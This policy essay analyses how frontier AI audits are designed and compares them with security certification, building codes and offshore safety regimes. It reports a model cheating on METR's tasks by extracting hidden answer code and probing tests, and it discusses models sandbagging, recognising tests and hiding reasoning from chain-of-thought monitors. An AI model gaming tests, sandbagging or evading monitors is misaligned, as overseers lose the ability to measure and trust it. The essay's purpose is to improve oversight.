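Some parts of the scale are exact enough for two auditors to apply in the same way. They could agree on whether they were able to switch off the safety filters, received records of computing use, or interviewed staff outside the safety team. They could probably also agree on whether a repeated test gave the company's result, if the company had fully recorded its methods. At level 3, they could establish who paid for the audit.

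Other parts depend on judgement. A level 1 auditor receives a "limited amount" of non-public information, and a level 2 auditor verifies "most or all" aspects of the company's argument that its system is safe. The scale does not specify how many evaluations to repeat at level 2, or how long to spend trying to get past the safeguards. One auditor might therefore award level 2 after repeating three evaluations, and another only after repeating thirty. Even the lists of access describe what is typical at each level rather than a strict minimum.

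## What auditors of frontier models decide for themselves

Suppose a criterion requires a developer to find out whether its model could break into a well-defended company network. Because this is a goal, whoever tests the model has to make at least eight choices:

| Choice | Lenient option | Demanding option |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Only the version about to go on sale | Also earlier versions, and models that only the company's staff use |
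| Safeguards | On, so the model refuses many requests | Off |
| Tools | None | A computer with internet access and hacking software |
| Elicitation | One standard prompt | Weeks of work on prompts and further training |
| Attempts | One per task | Hundreds per task |
| Scoring | Credit only for a complete break-in | Credit for each stage of the attack |
| Threshold | The developer acts if the model succeeds at most tasks | The developer acts after a single success |
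| Stopping point | The end of the planned tests | When new techniques no longer improve the results |

A developer that took every lenient option could truthfully report that its model had failed to break in. An auditor who repeated the evaluation with the same settings would probably confirm the result.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, considers the first choice critical. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have often received a model too late, shortly before release. The paper's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already tried a different approach in its *Frontier Risk Report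 (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get from it, while testing with them off shows what someone could get after stealing the model or defeating its protections. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers in cybersecurity and biology access to models with and without safeguards. Biology experts also tried their own scenarios on a version trained to answer any request, and scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert. The post does not give the scores.

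The same post describes an unusually demanding form of elicitation. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it further to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI asked outside organisations to review its methods because few of them could have repeated the training. It changed the training procedure in response to their comments, so even a developer with ample resources had not found the best way to elicit the model's abilities on its own.

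### Five percent, forty percent or near certainty

The number of attempts alone can decide the result. If a model succeeds at a task in 5 percent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*n*:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Whether a model "can do the task" depends on how many attempts it gets, and a goal-based criterion may not state that number. If a model succeeds on about 5 percent of attempts, a tester who makes ten attempts has a 60 percent chance of seeing no success, and might report that the model lacks the ability. The tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

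Better elicitation has a similar effect. If better tools raised a model's success rate from 1 to 5 percent per attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts would rise from 18 to 64 percent. Both improvements would look small to someone who made only one attempt.

The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. Criminals looking for a way into any of a thousand companies can tolerate many failures, and they will know when they have got in. Someone trying to grow a dangerous virus may need weeks for each attempt and may not recognise a correct set of instructions among ninety-nine wrong ones. A hundred attempts might therefore be too few to represent the criminals and more than someone growing a virus could realistically make.

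The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts across a hundred tasks might have a small chance at each task, or it might always solve the same five and never the others, in which case extra attempts would not help. An auditor needs the results for each task, not just the average score, to tell which is true.

### One model, three scores

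In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much scoring can matter (METR, 2026). METR used a standard set of software tasks and summarised the results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

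| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although METR scored the same model on the same tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. If a regulation had set a limit of 50 hours without a rule about cheating, the model would have been below it under the first method and above it under the other two.

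Each method has some merit. METR's usual method makes sense for measuring ordinary software skills, because an attempt that cheats does not show that the model can do the task as intended. But a model that breaks into its own test environment has shown an ability that matters to anyone worried about hacking. Discarding the attempts, which may seem neutral, left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

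METR also thought that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions could affect how often a model cheats. A prescribed test would therefore have to fix these as well as the scoring. METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, and therefore concluded that it did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR reached this most important conclusion by expert judgement, after the prescribed part of the evaluation had failed to give a clear answer.

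It can be just as difficult to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic stated in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

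A separate METR study shows how uncertain such figures are. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Even with a precise threshold of two, the choice of analysis could decide whether the company had crossed it.

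### The same criterion written three ways

People who write criteria can leave these choices open, limit them or make them in advance. The following versions of the criterion about company networks are invented, as are the numbers in them:

| Type | Text of the criterion |
|---|---|
| Goal | The developer must establish whether its model could break into a well-defended company network, and must minimise the risk of underestimating the model. |
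| Goal with minimum effort and disclosure | The developer must meet the same goal. It must test the model with safeguards on and off, provide the tools a skilled attacker would have, and make at least 60 independent attempts at each task. It must give the auditor the prompts, costs, results for each task, rules for scoring cheating, and reasons for stopping. |
| Prescribed test | The tester must run the release version, with safeguards off, on 20 tasks in a simulated network that the regulator supplies. The tester makes 60 attempts at each task with listed tools, standard prompts and a fixed computing budget. An attempt succeeds if the model copies a planted file without breaking listed rules. If the model succeeds at least once on five or more tasks, the developer may not release it without additional safeguards. |

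Under the first version, an experienced auditor could reject a single attempt at each task as inadequate, but would have to argue about what counts as adequate.

The second version resembles the Orange Book's guideline on testing, which set a minimum amount of effort but let the team choose the attacks. Sixty attempts leave less than a 5 percent chance of missing an ability that shows up once in twenty tries. The developer can still choose unsuitable tasks or write poor prompts, but it has to show the auditor that it did. It may also do more than the minimum if attackers develop better methods.

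The third version should give similar results whoever runs it. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. But someone has to choose the numbers, and small changes can reverse the outcome. If a model has a 1 percent chance of success in each attempt at every task, then with 60 attempts per task it would on average solve nine of the 20 tasks at least once and very probably exceed the limit. With five attempts per task, it would on average solve one and almost certainly pass.

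### How fixed tests wear out

Even well-chosen numbers may not stay suitable for long. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced the hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Once models score close to 100 percent, the test is of little use for comparing them.

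Saturation matters less for a test that only has to warn of a danger. If the network test shows that a model can break in, that warning remains valid when later models do better. But the regulator also needs to know how much more dangerous the later models are, and whether the safeguards it required for the first one are still enough. To find out, it would need harder tasks, and results from different years would then no longer be directly comparable.

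Developers can also spoil a test by training on it. If the questions or close copies are in the training data, a model may reproduce the answers without having the general ability. This can happen by accident, since developers collect much of their data from the internet. Training can also teach a model what graders reward without showing it the questions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which measure whether models behave as intended, but says it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

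It can be hard to tell measurement effects from real progress. When METR included models from all developers in its study of Anthropic's capability index, METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), joint research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. A published test with standard prompts is presumably easier to recognise than one an auditor has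 just designed.

Testers can look for signs that a model has recognised a test in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. OpenAI gave several outside organisations direct access to this text during its tests of GPT-5 so that they could identify sandbagging. But a model might learn to keep such signs out of the text. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also have detected worse tendencies. If future models showed far fewer problems, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. A good score on a fixed test of behaviour could therefore mean that training had made the model either safer or better at passing.

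Finally, test writers can't include dangers they have not thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. If a rule had required only the old evaluations, the model would presumably have passed.

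These weaknesses are a good reason to let auditors design new tests, but they don't affect every kind of prescribed requirement equally. A rule that testers must make 60 attempts, or must report how they scored cheating, does not become easier to meet when models improve, and a developer cannot train a model to satisfy it.

### Who makes the choices in current audits

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria rather than only validate the approach a company has chosen. In January 2026 they observed that developers usually gave outsiders access under individual contracts, rarely made the terms public, and could substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Companies and evaluators have since published more of these terms.

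In November 2025, OpenAI released extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the contracts defined confidential information to include anything an unreleased model produced. OpenAI offered to pay all of the testers, although some declined, and said that payment never depended on the results.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential material. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

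The attack on Hugging Face increased the pressure for deeper access. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

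The arrangements that followed differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; approved employees | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only; selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
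| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions, and results about internal-only models stay private |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

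That power had a large effect on METR's first major report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could have helped other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and which conclusions depended on them. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing but cannot check METR's interpretation of it, which matters because METR also said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

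OpenAI announced its own programme a month after Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Their freedom to decide what to test varies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of each project:

- METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Within the agreed access, it will set its own priorities and design its own searches and elicitation experiments.
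- Apollo Research will check four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control and that monitors would notice reasoning about such subversion.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review the evaluations that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff may also run some of their own tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the people Transluce sends. In return, Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to a safety committee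 of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the whole programme much weaker than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She argued that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion.

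Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also keep the most useful leads from being published. Apollo may at least report when OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, which would somewhat damage OpenAI's credibility. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

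Security vendors pay the laboratories that evaluate them, but some AI evaluators are funded differently. METR relies on donations, although AI companies give it free access and tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs. Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better.

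An evaluator can depend on a company that pays it nothing, because it needs access to the company's models to do its work. All the arrangements are voluntary, so a company could decline to renew one after an unwelcome report. The right to publish the terms and any refusals gives outsiders some chance of noticing if this happens.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards existed for embedded assessments, but there is one for third-party evaluations in general. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* describes this standard, AEF-1, in which the AI Evaluator Forum sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluators. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish a policy on how they disclose the vulnerabilities they find, and Transluce will use the standard to document its conditions at OpenAI. Requirements like these help outsiders judge an auditor's independence, but they do not specify how many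 attempts to make or how to score a model that cheats.

Cotra doubts that anyone is ready to settle such questions for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not yet make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no established methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She therefore considers much of the talk about auditing premature.

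## Whether the security precedent predicts the course of AI audits

Stated objectives did not by themselves weaken the Common Criteria, so anyone who expects AI audits to decline needs a better argument. There is one, and it starts from the evaluator's incentives:

1. A goal-based criterion leaves the evaluator to decide how much checking is enough.
2. An evaluator who wants the company's next contract gains by checking less.
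3. Outsiders rarely see the work, so effort sinks towards the least that the certifier will accept.
4. This happened under the Common Criteria from 1999 to 2009.
5. Detailed test requirements stop the decline, because an evaluator who skips a listed step has plainly broken the rules.
6. Criteria for frontier AI are mostly goals, and auditors need the developers' cooperation. Their audits will therefore decline too, unless someone writes detailed tests.

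Requirements written as goals leave evaluators a lot to decide, but whether evaluators gain by doing less depends on who employs them. Vendors could not replace the Orange Book's evaluators, who used its open-ended wording to demand more.

The evidence that laboratories put less effort into evaluations under the Common Criteria is mostly testimony. Critics described vendors who took their business to a second laboratory, and a 2006 review found that detailed test requirements were often missing. Nobody seems to have recorded how much work laboratories did on similar products from year to year. Smart cards are also a counterexample, because evaluators still attack the chips with lasers even though the makers pay the laboratories and the criterion states a goal.

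Detailed tests make it harder to skip steps, but a company can design its product around a fixed test. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites the Volkswagen diesel scandal as an example of gaming the rules. Software in the cars detected the official emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test.

The description of AI audits is mostly right, although METR and some other evaluators take no fees from the developers. The audits are too new to show a trend.

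A narrower claim still holds, which is that open wording gives evaluators discretion, and their incentives, skills and supervisors determine how they use it. It predicts decline only under certain conditions.

### Too many changes at once

The history of security certification cannot isolate the effect of wording, because governments changed several other things at about the same time:

| | Orange Book | Common Criteria, 1999 to 2009 | US profiles since 2009 |
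|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of tests | Mostly goals, with minimum effort | Mostly goals, with a common methodology | Mostly prescribed tests |
| Who chose the evaluator | The government | The vendor | The vendor |
| Who set the scope | The government, through fixed classes | Often the vendor | The profile's authors |
| Recognition abroad | None | Up to EAL4 | Since 2014, full recognition only for collaborative profiles or up to EAL2 |
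| What US government buyers asked for | C2, under a policy of 1987 | An evaluated product, under a policy of 2002 | Conformance to a profile |

The wording changed less between the first two columns than anything else did. If evaluations became laxer in those years, the wording was probably not the cause. But the dates do not show whether the cause was the choice of laboratory, the vendors' control over scope, mutual recognition or the buyers.

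These causes probably strengthened each other. Mutual recognition let vendors look for an easy laboratory abroad as well as at home. Buyers who needed a certificate only to satisfy a purchasing rule had little reason to object to a narrow Security Target. If the scope had been fixed, an easy laboratory would have helped vendors less.

After 2009, the wording and the control over scope both changed a great deal. Certificates for the same type of product are now easier to compare, perhaps because laboratories follow prescribed tests, or because exact conformance stops vendors from altering the requirements.

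The Orange Book is a useful case because its wording was open to interpretation but its evaluations did not involve commercial laboratories. However, it cannot show whether government evaluators would have stayed strict under the much heavier workload of the Common Criteria.

FIPS 140 suggests that exact tests can partly make up for letting vendors choose and pay their laboratories. But cryptographic computations have right answers, so this example can't show how much of the benefit comes from the exact wording of the tests and how much from the subject being tested.

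A study of other industries also suggests that wording is only part of the explanation. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American schemes that enforce security standards, in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They identified four elements that a scheme needs:

- an institution with enough authority, money and expertise
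- security requirements
- a way to verify compliance
- penalties or other means of enforcement

Schemes in which any of the four elements was weak had lower compliance and more security gaps. Mitch and colleagues relied on case studies and interviews, so they could not measure how much each element matters. Still, the Common Criteria before 2009 had trouble with at least three of them: capacity, requirements and enforcement.

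### New Zealand's leaking houses

New Zealand's building code looks like the best evidence from outside computing that inspection fails when rules set goals instead of detailed requirements. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the Building Act 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with a code, in force from January 1993, that stated how buildings should perform. Builders could still follow approved solutions of the old kind, or they could propose an alternative if comparisons, tests or expert advice showed that it met the code. The government wanted to encourage innovation and make building more efficient.

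Mediterranean-style houses became popular in New Zealand from the mid-1990s. They had no eaves, and a continuous layer of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene covered their walls. Many had no cavity behind the cladding to let water drain, and from 1995 the timber frames were often untreated. Wind drove heavy rain through cracks and joints, and the trapped water rotted the frames.

In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes built since 1992 had such problems. Its middle forecast was 42,000 homes, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion. Peter Dyer, who wrote a book on the affair, later estimated at least 174,000 homes and NZ$47 billion, according to the New Zealand Herald.

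But the Act of 1991 also ended the local councils' monopoly on inspection and let private certifiers compete with them. New Zealand introduced goals and a choice of inspector in the same law, much as the Common Criteria combined open criteria with a choice of laboratory.

Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, doubt that the performance-based code was the main cause. They point out that people decided on the new style and on untreated timber at different times and for different reasons. Each change removed one of the defences that had kept ordinary houses dry, and nobody foresaw the combined effect. The industry had also forgotten earlier cladding failures and knew little about overseas experience, and the authorities reacted slowly once houses began to leak. Mosley also cites political pressure to reduce building costs.

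Detailed rules might have prevented the disaster, since the old ones had in effect kept those defences together. But separate tests of the cladding and the timber could easily have missed the problem, because each material might have passed even though the wall as a whole would rot.

The building code's goal was strict. A contributor to the trade magazine Building Today insists that "not one leaky building" complied with the code. That is a fair point about the text, but it is a poor defence of the system, because homeowners needed someone to recognise a bad wall before it rotted and the code gave inspectors little help in doing so. The same contributor says the approved solutions barely covered three types of wall cladding and did not effectively cover windows at all.

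Private competition is not the full explanation either, because councils also approved leaking houses. North Shore City Council claimed that the national Building Industry Authority had found no fault with its inspection methods in 1995 but severely criticised the same methods in 2003. *The BIA and leaky buildings* recounts that the council failed to make the authority pay. If the council's claim was accurate, the body that was supposed to check the inspectors had also missed the problem.

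It was also unclear who was responsible for meeting the code. Layton reports that a 2009 government review found many designers thought it was the builder's job, while builders thought it was the council's. Many of the building companies had closed by the time homeowners sued, which left councils with much of the bill.

The government responded in 2004 with a new, more prescriptive Building Act that required councils to obtain accreditation. Private firms could still apply to do inspections, but none was registered when Layton wrote. The wording of the rules and the inspectors had again changed at the same time. Poor work continued under the stricter law. According to *NZ's $2.5 billion shoddy building bill*, a 2014 study found that 92 percent of the new houses it surveyed had compliance defects, though these were not necessarily leaks.

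Layton also tried to estimate whether the 1991 reform had been worthwhile. In Zuccollo and Hensen's summary, the net cost was about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 values, and an extra productivity gain of 1.8 percent a year would have offset it. The calculation is rough and does not show that such a gain occurred, but it is a reminder that flexible rules can have benefits as well as costs. The argument for flexible rules is weaker for AI if nobody can repair the worst failures.

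### Britain's offshore safety cases

Britain's offshore oil industry moved from more prescriptive rules towards goal-based regulation after the Piper Alpha disaster. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the North Sea platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every operator write a safety case, and regulations made this a requirement in the early 1990s.

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The operator of a platform has to identify what could cause a major accident and show how it controls the risks. It can choose its own methods, but may not operate the platform unless the regulator accepts the case. Independent specialists also check the equipment that matters most for safety.

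At the same time, the government moved responsibility for regulation from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. British waters have not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but the new regulator, better equipment and the industry's memory of the disaster may all have contributed. The case shows that a goal-based system can replace a prescriptive one without an obvious collapse in safety, but it does not prove that goals are better.

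The main contrast with New Zealand is in who did the checking:

| | New Zealand houses after 1991 | British offshore platforms after Piper Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the work | A council or a private certifier | One national regulator |
| Can the company choose another approver? | Yes, where a private certifier is available | No |
| Number of cases | Tens of thousands of building consents a year | A few hundred installations |
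| Who has to make the argument for safety? | Unclear in practice | The operator |

Frontier AI, like the offshore industry, involves few companies, so a regulator could examine every leading developer closely. New Zealand's councils could not have had a specialist study each house. But no AI regulator in Europe or the United States publicly requires developers to wait for the regulator to accept a full safety case. Developers also choose their auditors, as New Zealand builders could choose their inspectors.

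### Lessons that others have drawn for AI

Few people who compare AI with older industries blame the failures on goals. Baker thinks setting standards and testing systems against them is still the closest thing computer security has to an answer, though not a very good one. Baker also calls the history of its failures "in some ways the story of politics and policy" around the turn of the century, which puts more weight on institutions than on the wording of the criteria.

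Baker wrote this for a Microsoft project that compared eight fields, from civil aviation to genome editing. Microsoft's overview of the project divides many of them into two groups. Aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals require strict tests before use, which give strong assurance but are expensive and slow to adapt. Cybersecurity and bank stress testing are more flexible, and their tests may serve mainly to reveal risks rather than to trigger penalties.

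Experts in all eight fields agreed that early design choices are hard to undo. The Orange Book's military access controls, for example, shaped commercial evaluations for years after it was clear that few customers wanted them. AI regulators could make a similar mistake by committing to a list of tests that happens to suit the models of 2026.

Microsoft also draws a lesson from genome editing and nanoscience, where risks are hard to judge until someone applies the technology to a particular use. The lesson fits a medical chatbot better than a model that could help with a cyberattack, because the attacker chooses how to use that model. Microsoft develops and sells AI, so it would benefit from rules that shift more of the testing to particular applications. However, it also wants detailed technical standards for how to run tests, which would limit developers' freedom.

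In Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggested letting standards and tests "take you 80, 90% of the way" and then using judgement. He warned that an organisation can meet every requirement and still neglect the defences it knows to be most important. The percentages are not meant literally, but the advice suits AI audits, where standards should prescribe the routine work and leave the auditor time to investigate.

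In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi questions whether anyone can write the detailed requirements that pessimists want. A 1965 law required NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, to develop uniform computing standards for the federal government. In the first ten years, it spent nearly four-fifths of its budget for this work on the standards but published only 27. Many dealt with simple matters such as magnetic tape and county codes. A new standard took three years on average, or five if NIST worked with an outside industry group.

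NIST has since withdrawn nearly all of these standards. Its newer frameworks for cybersecurity, software and AI are voluntary and avoid concrete measures of success. Choi described them to Lawfare as guidance for organisations on planning for risks, detecting them and dealing with the harm. He concludes that there may be no single reasonable standard for software, and that lawmakers should not expect a central agency to provide an easy one if even NIST has retreated from uniform standards.

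This is a serious objection to a full set of prescribed AI tests, since several generations of models could appear in three years. But NIST's slow progress had more than one cause. Government auditors reported a dozen times in the first decade that the agency lacked the money and staff to do the job. And FIPS 140 has survived, so exact standards can last where the subject is narrow and the answers are clear.

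An article in Tech Policy Press recommends FIPS 140 as a model for published AI tests. In response to fears that publication would help people evade the tests, it notes that the best cryptographic algorithms are public too. The comparison is imperfect because publishing test questions lets a developer train a model on the answers, whereas publishing an algorithm does not reveal anyone's key.

Schuett and colleagues come closest to a direct answer. They place principles and rules at two ends of a scale and consider nine safety practices separately. They argue that reporting requirements can already be quite specific because governments know roughly what information they need. But they think requirements for evaluations should stay abstract for now, even in voluntary standards, because the science is young and a company usually knows best how to elicit its own model's abilities.

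Schuett and colleagues recommend combining broad principles with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and a rapid increase in regulators' expertise. They suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The requirements should probably become more specific as good practice emerges and regulators learn. But they note that American nuclear regulators moved toward less specific requirements from the 1990s, after detailed rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island.

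Schuett and colleagues' advice assumes that regulators can judge a company's methods more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, since spotting a poor experiment is easier than designing a good one for every future model. But regulators need people who can spot poor experiments, and the lead drafters of the EU Code's safety chapter worried that the AI Office had too few. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, and that this could justify either principles or rules. Companies may abuse the freedom that principles give them, or treat rules as boxes to tick.

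Brundage and colleagues, who would also leave auditors free to choose their methods, propose protections that the Common Criteria lacked or rarely used:

- standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor
- waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors
- an accreditation programme for auditors
- a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government and the power to withdraw accreditation

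The last proposal, modelled on the American body that oversees company auditors, would probably do more to prevent the problems of the Common Criteria than a longer list of tests. But someone would still have to use this oversight power, and governments could already withdraw approval from security laboratories. A commentator on the site PostQuantum similarly thinks that independent evaluation is not enough without independent checks on the evaluators' incentives.

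### What is different about AI models

The comparison with security products is weakest in design. An evaluator of an operating system can start from a requirement, find the part of the design that is supposed to meet it, and read the code. A developer of a language model writes the training program and chooses the data, but no engineer writes the billions of numbers that training produces. Although the developer may describe how the model should behave, it has no document that explains which numbers make the model refuse a dangerous request.

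Auditors therefore cannot deepen an AI audit by asking for a fuller design specification, as security evaluators did. They can examine the training data, the model's internal activity, records of its behaviour and the company's decisions. These are useful, but they do not yet let an auditor trace a requirement through to its implementation. Behavioural tests are therefore more important for AI than for operating systems, but also less conclusive, because the auditor cannot use the design to judge whether good results should continue under other conditions.

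AI models also change faster than the products that certification schemes usually cover. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want regular deep audits, extra reviews after major changes and automatic monitoring in between. A certificate that lasts several years would make little sense.

Rapid change favours goals over fixed tests, but it also puts pressure on auditors. If a developer releases a model every few months, an auditor who asks for another six weeks may use up much of the developer's lead over its competitors.

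The third difference could make AI audits better than the earlier security evaluations. Governments made those evaluations less thorough partly because expert work was expensive, and AI can do some of that work. A model can run thousands of test attempts, read the transcripts and compare a company's claims with its records. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could also summarise material too sensitive for the auditor to see directly.

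Using AI models for audit work would weaken the old trade-off between specificity and depth. A regulator could prescribe many routine tests and still expect auditors to spend most of their own time on open-ended investigation. But a model from the company under audit may share the faults it is supposed to find, so auditors would need to use models from several developers and check a sample of the work themselves. AI assistance also would not give auditors access that the developer refuses, or make them willing to publish an unwelcome result.

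### Conditional predictions

The precedent does not support a single forecast for AI audits, but it does suggest what to expect from different arrangements:

| If | Then probably | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria stay open, developers choose their auditors and nobody reviews the work | Audits become quicker and less demanding | Two auditors reach different verdicts on one model, and the developer keeps the more lenient one |
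| Criteria stay open, but a public body reviews audits and can bar auditors | Auditors demand more, and the criteria gradually become more specific | Developers complain about invented requirements, and the body publishes rulings on disputed points |
| Regulators prescribe tests and let auditors see less of the company | Results become consistent, but audits miss new dangers | A model passes every required test and then causes harm of a kind that none of them covered |
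| Countries accept each other's audits before they agree on methods | Developers go wherever audits are easiest | Most audits move to one country or firm, and other governments limit recognition |
| Customers or insurers require an assurance level but do not read the reports | Developers seek high levels for a narrow scope | Advertisements mention the level but not which models and risks the audit covered |
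| AI makes routine audit work much cheaper and developers keep granting access | Audits become more specific without losing depth | Auditors repeat a larger share of developers' evaluations without charging more |

Honest auditors can reach different verdicts by chance, so disagreements need careful interpretation. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts, and two equally careful auditors each make ten independent attempts. Each has about a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one success. They would disagree about whether the model can do the task if only one of them saw a success, which has a probability of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48 percent. With 59 attempts each, they would disagree only about 9 percent of the time.

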